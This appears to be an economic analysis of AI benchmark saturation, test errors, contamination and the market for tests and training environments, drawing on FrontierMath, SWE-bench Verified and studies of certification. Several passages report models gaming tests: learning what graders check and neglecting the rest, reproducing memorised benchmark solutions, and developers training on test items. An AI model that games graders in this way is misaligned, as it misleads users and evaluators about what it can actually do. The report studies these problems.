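Epoch AI's FrontierMath saturated even though it was mostly secret. When it launched in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of its problems. In July 2025 Epoch AI added a harder set, Tier 4, with 50 research-level problems. Most of the problem writers were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who spent weeks on a short research project and then reduced the result to an answer that a program could check. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), the best score at launch was about 5%, and Epoch AI suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. The test barely separated the models at that point, because most leading models scored zero, according to Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025).

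GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% of the non-public problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38%. Leaked problems are unlikely to explain these scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 non-public Tier 4 problems, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems OpenAI could not see and 25% of those it could. The difference is not statistically significant, but a leak would push it in the opposite direction.

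FrontierMath's problems had more errors than first thought. Epoch AI's early second reviews had found mistakes in about 1 problem in 20. QbitAI reports that OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models, and that Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems, which mathematicians checked one by one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports "small but critical errors" in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The first reviews had missed most of them. Models had to be very good at mathematics before their disagreement with an answer key was a useful sign of an error in the key.

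The corrected version came out on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones, leaving 43. If no model could score on those 19 problems, the highest possible score on the original 50 was about 62%. Part of the rise in scores after June therefore comes from the repairs, and the launch score of 5% is not strictly comparable with later ones.

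Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 the day it was released. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 problems that remain private. It also solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that this solution was close to his own.

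Tier 4 lasted 14 months. For much of the first year, most models scored near the bottom of the scale, and by the time Epoch AI had repaired the test, the best model was already near the top. The audit made the scores more accurate, but it kept Tier 4 useful for ranking the best models for only about three more months.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified lost its value for different reasons. OpenAI created it in August 2024 by cleaning up an older coding test. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Developers soon reported scores on it with almost every major release. By early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the test were responsible.

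*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that required a detail the instructions never mentioned. One test required a function called get_annotation, so a program that did the same job under any other name failed. Other tests checked for features the instructions hadn't asked for. One problem came from a change that had fixed three bugs, and its tests covered all three even though the instructions described only one.

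The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found difficult, but it still amounts to about 82 of the test's 500 problems, or 16%. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models were already at 81%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

To check whether the problems had leaked, OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

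SWE-bench Verified's faulty tests and leaked solutions made each other worse. When a test requires a function name that the instructions don't mention, a model has to guess it unless it can reproduce it from the original fix in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those problems are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-problem test, more than the whole field had gained in six months. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro in the meantime, although it found milder signs of leaks there too. It also planned to invest in private tests written by experts, an approach it called "resource-intensive".

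### Replacing the items

The most direct way to renew a test is to write new questions. LiveBench draws its questions from recent sources so that models are less likely to have been trained on them. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) describe LiveBench as a benchmark that limits contamination. But new questions that are no harder than the old ones will not distinguish between models that already do well on the old ones. The replacements have to be harder, which makes them more expensive to write.

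New items also make scores harder to compare over time. Unless someone runs older models on the new items, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or an easier test. Rerunning models is expensive even for small repairs. When Epoch AI corrected the wording of a single Tier 4 problem in January 2026, it reran that problem on every model that had scored above 10%. Some older models may no longer be available to rerun.

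Burnham recommends that builders publish a small batch of the hardest items first, to reduce the risk of writing a test that is already out of date. If models solve those items, the builder has lost a few weeks of work instead of six months. The drawbacks are that the first version is less polished and more of the test becomes public.

Epoch AI has also tested models on problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 open problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. There is no answer key to leak or get wrong, although a problem can still be mistranslated into Lean. Each attempt is limited to $300 and 72 hours, so testing one model on all 68 problems can cost up to $20,400. In the first round, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the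 other four models scored zero, so the test could not rank those four.

Unsolved problems also run out. According to Epoch AI's online record of *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 problems by 29 October, after about two months. Later models may be trained on those proofs, so a fair comparison would have to exclude the solved problems, and there are few others of the same quality to replace them.

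### Scales without a top

Some tests have no fixed maximum difficulty. In MirrorCode, the test in which models rebuild existing programs, the builder can raise the difficulty by choosing a larger program, from about ten lines of code to tens of millions. Tom Adamczewski, who developed it, says that models had mastered many of the early tasks before its release. Larger programs leave room to measure further improvement, but each attempt takes longer and costs more. Measuring how long people would need also becomes impractical, and Adamczewski calls his own estimates guesses. The method works only for tasks with a precise definition of success.

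Optimisation problems offer another kind of open-ended scale, since an AI can keep making a program faster or a model better after it passes the human record. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives the example of PostTrainBench, which measures how well AI systems can improve other models through further training. The human baseline is 51.1%, the score of models trained by human teams, and AI systems can score higher. Scores above the baseline have no obvious meaning, so a buyer who understands "as good as a professional" may not understand a gain of five points beyond that.

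A test with no maximum score can still fail if its tasks are too easy. METR's time-horizon measure rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. METR had a limited supply of long tasks, and by August 2026 Epoch AI was describing the measure as saturated.

Epoch AI also combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it put GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, so it still separated the leaders after Tier 4 no longer did. Calculating the index is cheap compared with building a benchmark. But the index inherits most of the limitations of the tests it combines, as Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges. It also needs a steady supply of unsaturated benchmarks, which somebody else may have paid for.

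### Tasks from real users

Real work keeps supplying new tasks, so tests based on it are hard to exhaust, and a buyer can see why the tasks matter. The Remote Labor Index takes projects from freelancing platforms and has people compare the AI's work with a human freelancer's. Andon Café goes further by having an AI agent own and operate a real café.

Open-ended, real-world tests are slow and expensive to mark because success is a matter of judgement. Two models rarely face the same conditions, and nobody can rerun a month of trading at a café to see whether the result was luck. Epoch AI expects much of this work to consist of repeated case studies. These can show what an AI can do, but they are a poor basis for ranking models.

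Evaluators can save money by submitting AI work to people who already judge human work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. Epoch AI suggests doing the same with law reviews, scientific conferences and short-story competitions. Evaluators must then accept someone else's timetable and standards, and they need judges who are willing to read the extra entries.

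### Uses for an old test

A saturated test can no longer rank the best models, but it may still detect a model that has got worse. Software developers run regression checks to see whether a new version has broken something that used to work, and AI developers can use old benchmarks the same way. If every recent model scored about 95% and the next one scores 85%, something has probably gone wrong. This requires no new test items, and leaks matter less because the developer is comparing its own models with one another. However, a model can also get worse in ways the old test doesn't measure.

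Old tests can also serve as safety thresholds. A regulator or developer might decide that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete a certain set of dangerous tasks. The test remains useful for this purpose even when several models pass, because it only has to show whether each one has reached the threshold. A low score on a sound test is some evidence that a model lacks the ability. However, the test cannot show how far beyond the threshold a model is, so anyone who wants to set a higher threshold still has to pay for a harder test.

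Errors in a test matter more when it is used to check whether a model has reached a danger threshold than when it is used to rank models. If a sixth of the items were impossible to pass, as may have been the case for SWE-bench Verified, no model could reach a 90% threshold, however dangerous it was. An old test used this way still needs its answer key and marking checked, even if nobody writes new items for it.

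## When a test earns back its cost

A test that costs $500,000 and becomes outdated within a year or two can still pay for itself if a few buyers start paying early. A simple calculation of how much they would have to pay suggests that price is not the main reason so few organisations buy such tests.

### A break-even formula

Let C be the cost of building a test, N the number of buyers, and p the price each of them pays per month at the start. Assume that the test's value, and with it the price buyers will accept, falls at a steady rate of k per month. After t months each buyer pays p × e^(−kt), and the builder's total income over the life of the test is

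N × ∫ p e^(−kt) dt = Np / k

The test pays for itself if Np/k is at least C. The rate k is easier to picture as a half-life of 0.693/k months, the time in which the value halves.

Suppose C is $500,000 (roughly the cost of Mercor's APEX), there are five buyers and the half-life is 12 months. Then k is about 0.058, and each buyer must start by paying about $5,800 a month. With a half-life of 6 months, the starting price is about $11,600 a month. Each buyer pays $100,000 in total either way, but must pay it sooner when the half-life is shorter.

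Half of the income arrives within the first half-life, so delays are expensive. If the builder of a test with a 6-month half-life takes three months to find buyers, it loses 29% of its potential income and has to charge about $16,300 instead of $11,600. The formula also counts small payments from the distant future, when the buyers will probably have left. FrontierMath's Tier 4 saturated after 14 months. If all five buyers of a test with a 12-month half-life cancelled after 14 months, the builder would have collected only 55% of the expected total and would have needed a starting price of about $10,400.

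The assumption that a test's value falls smoothly from the first day is too simple. Tier 4 hardly separated the leading models at first, so its value for ranking them probably rose before it fell. The builder of a very hard test may have to wait before the test is most useful.

### Failed tests, running costs and staff

Building is only part of the cost. Let q be the share of a company's tests that find buyers, m the monthly cost of running and selling a test, and T the number of months it stays on sale. The test then breaks even if

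(Np/k) × (1 − e^(−kT)) ≥ C/q + mT

As an invented example, suppose that half of a company's tests fail, so each successful one has to recover $1 million. Suppose also that the company spends $10,000 a month running new models and $25,000 a month on the people who maintain and sell the test. These monthly costs do not shrink as the test ages, so the company should withdraw it once its income falls below $35,000 a month. That happens after about 24 months with the longer half-life and about 16 months with the shorter one.

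| Costs to recover from five buyers | Starting price per month, 12-month half-life | Starting price per month, 6-month half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Building one test | $5,800 | $11,600 |
| Building, when half of all tests fail | $11,600 | $23,100 |
| The same, plus running costs and staff | $28,300 | $42,800 |

In the last row, each buyer pays $368,000 over 24 months or $312,000 over 16 months. If only two buyers share the costs of the longer-lived test, each must pay $920,000 in total, starting at about $70,900 a month.

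A company could instead sell a test that it keeps up to date. Esposito and Zhang describe validity as a stock that loses a share δ in each period and grows only when the builder adds new items:

next period's validity = (1 − δ) × this period's validity + renewal

A test with a 12-month half-life loses 5.6% of its validity a month, and renewal has to replace that loss to keep validity constant. If new items cost as much as the old ones, renewing a $500,000 test costs about $28,000 a month, or $5,600 for each of five buyers. This renewal cost is close to the first price in the table, but it never falls, and Esposito and Zhang expect it to rise as models improve.

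Even the higher prices are small for the largest AI developers. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) cites reports that companies spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Running GPT-6 Astra once through Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 cost more at list prices than a $28,300 one-month subscription. A university or a small company might find that price too high, but a leading developer could pay it. If it doesn't, that is probably because of what it can get for free, what it can bargain for, or what it can't check before buying.

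### Free use of published tests

In the formula, N counts only the users who pay, and a published test may have none. Suppose a test costs $500,000 to build and five developers each value it at $150,000. Together they value it at $750,000, which is more than it costs, but none would build it alone. If the builder plans to publish the test, each developer does best by letting the other four pay.

If each developer valued the test at $600,000, all five would waste money by building their own, spending $2.5 million in total on what one shared test could provide for $500,000. Esposito and Zhang think this is already happening among companies that use AI. They see firms paying separately for human review, attempts to provoke failures, and monitoring after release, without adding to a shared set of tests. Some of this duplication is useful, because a company's own test can stay secret and match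 its own work, but much of the effort probably goes into solving the same problems again.

A builder that keeps its test items private can charge for access to them, but not for reading the published scores. A compulsory contribution would collect money from more of those who benefit. Brundage and colleagues list an industry-wide levy as one possible way to pay auditors, and say that even a small levy could in some cases fund many more of them. They do not yet recommend any payment method, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

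### How far private investment falls short

In Esposito and Zhang's model, a private builder spends too little on a test because it collects only a fraction α, its appropriability, of the test's value to society. The size of the shortfall depends on how quickly the returns diminish. As an illustration, suppose that an investment of I dollars creates a value to society of

V = 2 × √($1,000,000 × I)

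Here each extra dollar adds more than a dollar of value until investment I reaches $1 million, at which point the test is worth $2 million. A builder who collects half of the value stops investing at $250,000. One who collects a fifth stops at $40,000, 4% of the best amount, and produces a test worth $400,000. On this curve, investment is proportional to the square of α, the share of the value the builder collects. If returns diminished faster, the shortfall would be smaller.

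The result depends on Esposito and Zhang's assumption that value rises smoothly with validity, with each improvement worth a little less than the one before. This is plausible for a test that ranks models, but less so for a danger threshold, where a test may be useless until someone has repaired its faulty items and valuable immediately afterwards. In that case, a builder who can't collect enough to pay for the whole repair will do none of it, leaving a useless test instead of the slightly inferior one that their model predicts.

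They also assume that each further improvement costs more than the last. That assumption fits expert-written items, but AI has made some kinds of item very cheap to produce.

Another assumption is that the builder collects the same fraction of every kind of value. In practice, buyers can see that a test has 400 tasks instead of 200, but they can't see a second review of each answer key, so a builder may earn a good return on the extra tasks and almost nothing on the reviews. The builder would then divide its spending badly as well as spend too little.

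The most doubtful assumption is that α, which nobody has measured, always lies between 0 and 1. α is almost certainly below 1 for an independent builder whose scores everyone can read. But a developer's private gain from a test may exceed the test's value to society, because some of that gain comes from its rivals' income. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), a model's rank on leaderboards correlates with its commercial adoption. If a private test helped one developer take $10 million of business from a rival whose model was nearly as good, the developer would gain $10 million and customers would gain very little. The developer might therefore spend more on that test than would be best for society.

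This does not help the independent builder, because the developer profits from a high score whether or not the test is valid. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *GAPERON*, their paper on training a family of French and English language models. They considered removing benchmark questions from their training data but decided against it because they would be compared with models whose developers had not done so thoroughly. They also deliberately trained one variant on test questions, which made its scores competitive, with only a moderate loss in the quality of its writing. A developer in this position has a reason to pay for good scores, and perhaps for practice material, but a stricter test might only reveal its own model's weaknesses.

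### Bargaining when buyers are few

The break-even formula assumes the builder can set its price, but a builder with five possible customers may not be able to. Once the test exists, the $500,000 has already been spent, and the builder gains from any sale that covers the cost of serving the customer. A buyer who knows this can offer far less than the test is worth.

Suppose each of the five buyers values the test at $200,000, and serving each one costs $10,000. If buyer and builder split the $190,000 gain from each sale evenly, the buyer pays $105,000 and the builder keeps $95,000 after the cost of service. Five sales leave the builder with $475,000, which is $25,000 less than the test cost to build. A builder that foresaw this loss would not build the test, even though it is worth $1 million to the buyers.

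A large developer can bargain harder than most buyers. It employs people who could write a test themselves, so it will not pay more than its own version would cost. It can also threaten to leave. If one of five equal buyers leaves, the break-even price for the others rises by a quarter, and if one of two leaves, the price doubles for the other.

A commission avoids much of this difficulty because the buyer commits before the builder spends the money. OpenAI, for example, commissioned 300 problems for FrontierMath. But a buyer who pays for the whole test may want access or exclusive rights, which make the test harder to sell to anyone else. Several buyers could instead sign up in advance, but then each has a reason to wait for the others.

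The builder's position improves if customers come to expect a score from its test, because a developer that refuses to take part may then look as if it has something to hide. Few tests become this expected, and the builder of a new one can't count on it when trying to raise the first $500,000.

### Akerlof's market for lemons

Buyers also have to judge a test before they have used it. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how this kind of uncertainty can destroy a market. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price.

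In Akerlof's model, the quality of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car should change hands. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, and nobody will pay 1. If the price falls, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw too, and the average falls again. At any price p, the cars on offer are worth only 0.75p on average to buyers, so no car is sold.

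Something similar could happen with tests. Suppose half the builders check their items thoroughly, which costs $100,000 per customer and produces a test worth $150,000. The other half spend $10,000 per customer on a careless test worth $20,000. A buyer who can't tell the tests apart expects an average value of $85,000 and will pay no more than that. The careful builders can't cover their costs, so they stop building. Only careless tests remain, and they sell for $20,000 or less, even though buyers would have paid for the better ones.

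A builder has few uses for a finished test except to sell it, whereas a car owner who dislikes the price can keep driving the car. Careful builders therefore leave the market before they build, and those who have already built a good test may sell it at a loss.

The largest developers are also much better at judging a test's quality than Akerlof's buyers were at judging cars. They can run a test on models whose relative abilities they already know, check whether it ranks them sensibly, and ask their own experts to examine the failures. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified this way, but only after the industry had relied on it for more than a year. A bank choosing a model, or an investor who sees only the final score, is closer to Akerlof's buyers.

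Sometimes the seller doesn't know a test's quality either. Epoch AI's first reviews of FrontierMath, for example, missed most of its errors. Akerlof notes that when buyers and sellers are equally uncertain, trade can continue at a price that reflects the expected quality. Buyers then keep paying for tests with faults that nobody has found, and builders who check more carefully may earn no more for it.

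Akerlof describes several remedies. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a test builder could offer refunds for faulty items. A brand name lets buyers retaliate by no longer buying from a company that disappoints them. This works best for a builder that expects to sell many tests. Licensing sets a minimum standard, as it does for doctors and lawyers, but someone then has to decide which evaluators deserve a licence.

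Showing buyers a sample of the items is a more obvious remedy, but it has a drawback that a test drive doesn't. Buyers could train on the items they see, and a few items may reveal the format of the rest. Buyers could instead look for outward signs of quality, such as whether the builder keeps its items secret. Dave and colleagues simulated the effect of secrecy with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and up to 13 benchmarks. Moving from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test. If it holds for real benchmarks, secrecy alone is an unreliable sign that a test predicts how satisfied customers will be.

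### Lizzeri's certifier

A certifier, a business that inspects products and vouches for their quality, could in principle solve the lemons problem, but its most profitable certificate may contain very little information. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, found that in one class of markets a monopoly certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, and can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

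Suppose AI models are worth between $0 and $100 to customers, spread evenly, and only their developers know which are good. A single certifier sells a "tested" badge for $49. Customers assume that a model without the badge is worthless, and they will pay $50, the average value, for a model with it. Every developer buys the badge to avoid looking like the worst, and gains a dollar by doing so. The certifier collects $49 of every $50 customers spend, and customers know no more about any model than before.

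A certifier can get sellers to reveal what they already know about their products, or it can test the products and produce new information. Celik and Strausz (2026) separate these two roles in *Informative Certification*. In their main example, each seller has a private estimate of the chance that its product is good, and these estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Better information about quality creates value by helping the buyer choose the right quantity. The values in the table are in the model's own units.

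| Arrangement | Total value created | Certifier's income |
|---|---|---|
| No certifier | 0.25 | None |
| One certificate with no information | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The same certificate at a range of prices | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A perfect test, priced so that every seller takes it | 0.50 | 0 |

The third arrangement works because buyers can see which price a seller chose and believe that a seller who paid more has a better product. The extra sales income exactly equals the extra fee, so sellers have no reason to lie, and the certifier reveals everything they know without running a test. The perfect test creates the most value, but sellers with very poor prospects will pay almost nothing for it, so a certifier that wants to include every seller earns nothing.

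In this example, the certifier's best choice is to do no testing at all. More generally, Celik and Strausz prove that a monopoly certifier fully reveals what sellers already know but supplies too little new information, even when testing costs it nothing. An informative test is worth more to sellers with good products, so if the certifier offers one cheaply to weaker sellers, it has to leave the stronger ones more profit to keep them from choosing the cheap contract. When information is valuable enough, the strongest sellers still get a perfect test.

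These models fit a paid safety certificate better than a benchmark. An AI developer knows things about its systems from internal testing that outsiders don't, and it would look bad without a certificate if most of its competitors had one. A dominant auditor could then earn more from a certificate that is easy to get than from a thorough investigation, especially since thorough investigations are expensive. The models don't describe a developer that buys a private test to find weaknesses in its own system, because that developer wants the information for itself and an uninformative test would be worthless to it.

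The conclusion also weakens when customers have other sources of information. They can try most AI models cheaply and compare them on public benchmarks, so a missing badge doesn't make a model look worthless. Several evaluators already compete, and Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

It also matters that developers can improve their products, whereas Lizzeri's sellers have products of fixed quality. According to *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013), when sellers choose how much to invest in quality, a certifier has to reveal information because sellers otherwise have no incentive to invest. *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* reaches a less reassuring result for a monopoly certifier, which reveals more than a minimal amount but still blurs its signals of quality.

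Charging customers instead of sellers would not necessarily help. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that when sellers pay for certification, customers can infer that the seller of an uncertified product probably had something to hide. Customers can't infer this when they are the ones paying. The certifier then also has a reason to obstruct other sources of information, because customers who can already judge quality don't need to buy its reports.

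### Newer models of benchmark design

Recent formal work looks at how benchmarks influence developers' spending. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model a benchmark designer who decides how much each item counts towards the total score. A developer then decides how much effort to put into improving its model. With a single item, the best weight is

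v = xw / (x + rs)

Here w is the value to society of better performance on the item, x is how easily the developer can improve, s is the random variation in the score, and r is the developer's dislike of risk. If w, x and rs are all 1, the weight is 0.5. If the designer cuts s to a quarter of its original value, the weight and the developer's improvement both rise to 0.8. A noisy test discourages effort because the developer can't be sure that real progress will show up in the score.

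A more accurate test can lead to better AI models as well as better information about them. The users who benefit may never have heard of the test, and its builder has no obvious way to charge them, which is another reason to expect underinvestment in tests. But Haupt and colleagues assume a designer who wants to maximise the total benefit to society and never has to cover the test's costs, so their model doesn't show who would pay for the improvement.

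Haupt and colleagues also audited items from standard academic benchmarks, using a survey of 1,500 workers to estimate which improvements people would value. Very few items, especially in the mathematics benchmarks, involved the kinds of work that the workers most wanted AI to improve. Worker preferences leave out scientific uses and safety, and they are only one measure of social value, as the researchers acknowledge. A commercial test builder would have a different bias, because it would choose items according to what its few customers wanted to measure.

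*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) considers developers that value first place on several leaderboards, such as one for all models and another for small or cheap ones. These developers have a reason to enter weak models that can win only in a narrow category. An evaluator that charged for entry could therefore attract more paid entries by adding categories, even if the extra rankings didn't help anyone choose a model.

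*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) treats the leaderboard as a contest in which developers divide their spending among abilities such as coding and mathematics, each trying to win as many comparisons with its rivals as possible. Every win for one developer is a loss for another, so the average win rate stays at 50% however much they all spend. Each developer's gain therefore comes at its rivals' expense, as do the private gains that complicate the underinvestment result.

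They compared the model with data from LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers, and OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models. Developers improved most in the categories where they were behind, which suggests a demand for tests that locate weaknesses. The leading models also became more closely matched, so telling them apart will take more precise tests.

Developers nevertheless kept their particular strengths. In one of Raman and colleagues' theoretical examples, each of two developers is four times as productive as the other at one ability and invests only in that ability. If real developers specialised that much, a test of a single ability might have one or two serious buyers instead of five. With two buyers and a 12-month half-life, the starting price needed just to recover the $500,000 cost of building the test would rise from $5,800 to about $14,400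 a month.

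## What AI developers buy

The largest AI developers can afford a $500,000 test, but how much they will pay for a valid one depends on what they want it for. They also buy training material that closely resembles test items, in a market much larger than the one for tests. Prices in that larger market are the best available guide to what developers will pay for a well-made task.

### What developers use tests for

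Developers most often use tests to guide research. A model changes a little every day as researchers try different training methods, and they call each saved version a checkpoint. A developer has hundreds of unreleased checkpoints for every model it releases, according to *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a discussion among employees of Mechanize, which sells tasks to AI developers. The developer needs scores for these checkpoints because otherwise nobody would notice if a new training method was making the model worse.

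Neighbouring checkpoints differ so little that random noise can easily hide the difference. Suppose a test has 200 tasks and a checkpoint has a 60% chance of solving each one. If researchers run every task once, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is about 4.9 percentage points, so they can't reliably detect a 2-point improvement. Running every task 25 times cuts the standard error to about 1 point. But if the test rewards the wrong behaviour, researchers will still pick the wrong training method and build later work on it. A more valid test is probably worth more for this purpose than for any other.

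Developers also need tests to check the training data they buy. According to Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese data trade, large developers train a model with and without a supplier's data, compare the results, and permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't help. An order of 10,000 items can cost 10 million to 30 million yuan (about $1.5 million to $4.4 million), so a misleading test could lead to an expensive mistake.

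Before a release, a developer must decide whether the new model is good enough to offer. A more valid test is worth more when that decision is close, and adds almost nothing when the new model is obviously better than the old one. If a bad release would cost $20 million, and a better test cuts the chance of one from 10% to 5%, the better test is worth $1 million.

For marketing, a developer wants a high score that customers will believe, so a test's validity helps only to the extent that customers can recognise it. A realistic test can be persuasive. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) call OpenAI's GDPval the best example of a shift from academic questions towards useful work. They report that experts judged GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than a professional's about 71% of the time. Customers can understand that result more easily than a score on physics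 questions, although Kourabi and Patel note that GDPval leans towards unusually specific digital work.

A developer that buys tests for marketing may prefer an invalid one. Huxiu alleges that some Chinese data companies publish a benchmark and then sell developers a "sprint pack" of training data from the same source, which raises their scores on the benchmark. A developer that buys such a pack is paying for a score it knows is misleading. It is unclear how common the practice is.

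Developers also test models to meet safety commitments. Several have promised to check new models for dangerous abilities and to add safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, and some laws will require outside audits. A faulty test can raise a false alarm, which costs the developer money through unnecessary safeguards or a delayed release. It can also miss a real danger, so the model is released and much of the harm may fall on other people. Developers therefore have a stronger financial reason to fix tests that raise false alarms than tests that miss dangers. Fear of lawsuits or a wish to prevent harm can reduce this imbalance.

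### One task, two uses

A test item and a training environment have the same three parts: an instruction, a simulated setting where the model acts, and a grader that scores the result. In an example from Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the trade for Epoch AI, the setting is a copy of Excel. The instruction might be to make a table of revenue by region from raw data, and the grader compares the model's table with a correct one.

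When developers use a task as a test, they record the model's score and leave the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task many times, and the developer adjusts it to behave more like it did in the high-scoring attempts. Developers can also show a model successful attempts as examples to imitate.

Reinforcement learning works by comparing attempts, so a model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts fail or all succeed. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, 64 attempts have about a 73% chance of including a success. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Tasks of medium difficulty are also the best for ranking models, so many tasks could be used for either training or evaluation.

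Training on a task spoils it as a test because the model may remember the answer. The model may also learn what the grader checks, which affects its scores on other tasks. Mechanize's employees argue that training on tasks with unstated requirements, like the faulty ones in SWE-bench Verified, rewards a model for guessing what the grader checks and neglecting whatever isn't checked. They see the results in ordinary use. For instance, when a model builds a pop-up window with a text box, the window often closes and loses the text if the user drags the mouse past its edge while selecting words, which automatic tests rarely cover.

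Mechanize's GBA Eval shows how a narrow check can mislead. Models have 24 hours to write a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. They can watch a perfect version run, but most only check that games start, and none plays the games. Their programs typically work well at start-up and badly once play begins. A grader that checked only the first few seconds would have scored these programs highly, and training on it would have reinforced the models' habit of testing only whether games start.

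To keep a test useful, a developer must also exclude records of past attempts from its training data. This takes deliberate effort because, according to Kourabi and Patel, developers save logs from training environments and reuse them in later stages of training.

Test builders can also sell their tasks as training material, even if a test leaks or its buyers lose interest. This works less well for a saturated test, since models already solve most of its tasks and would learn little from them.

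Many companies sell both tests and training material. Mercor's chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company's evaluation and training work for developers and ordinary companies draws on the same experts and methods. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million for environments that both train and test AI agents, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026). Sharing a workforce lowers costs, but if the people who wrote a test also write training tasks, those tasks may resemble the test closely enough to inflate scores.

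### Prices for training environments

Barber and Denain's January 2026 study is the most detailed public source on prices. They spoke to nine people and received written answers from another nine. These 18 people worked at companies that build environments, at leading AI developers and at newer, smaller developers. The sample is small and includes sellers, who benefit if buyers expect high prices, but multiple interviewees agreed on the usual price of a task.

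| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| Replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One contract | Often six to seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

The $20,000 tasks involve especially complex software engineering. One researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, enough to buy between 150 and 2,500 tasks at the usual prices.

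Buyers can spread the price of a replica over the many tasks it supports. A copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks, so a $300,000 replica with 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each, and a $20,000 website with 200 tasks adds $100. The website price comes from the research company SemiAnalysis. Kourabi and Patel, who work there, report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of such replicas, which it can reuse for later models. At $20,000 each, 200 replicas would cost $4 million.

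Two founders independently estimated that if a task sells for $1,000 without exclusive rights, one developer would pay $4,000 to $5,000 to be its only buyer. The seller therefore needs four or five ordinary customers to match one exclusive sale. According to Kourabi and Patel, almost all of these sellers have fewer than 20 employees and serve one to three customers, and most sell under exclusive contracts. With so few customers, exclusivity is usually the better deal for the seller, even though it keeps the task from other developers who could have used it.

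Total spending is harder to establish. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the investment firm Wing VC, gives a much lower estimate of Anthropic's spending with coding and computer-use suppliers, at tens of millions of dollars a year, growing three- to fivefold into 2026. If spending started at $50 million, it would grow to between $150 million and $250 million. Even $1 billion is small compared with OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing for research and development, which Barber and Denain put at about $19 billion.

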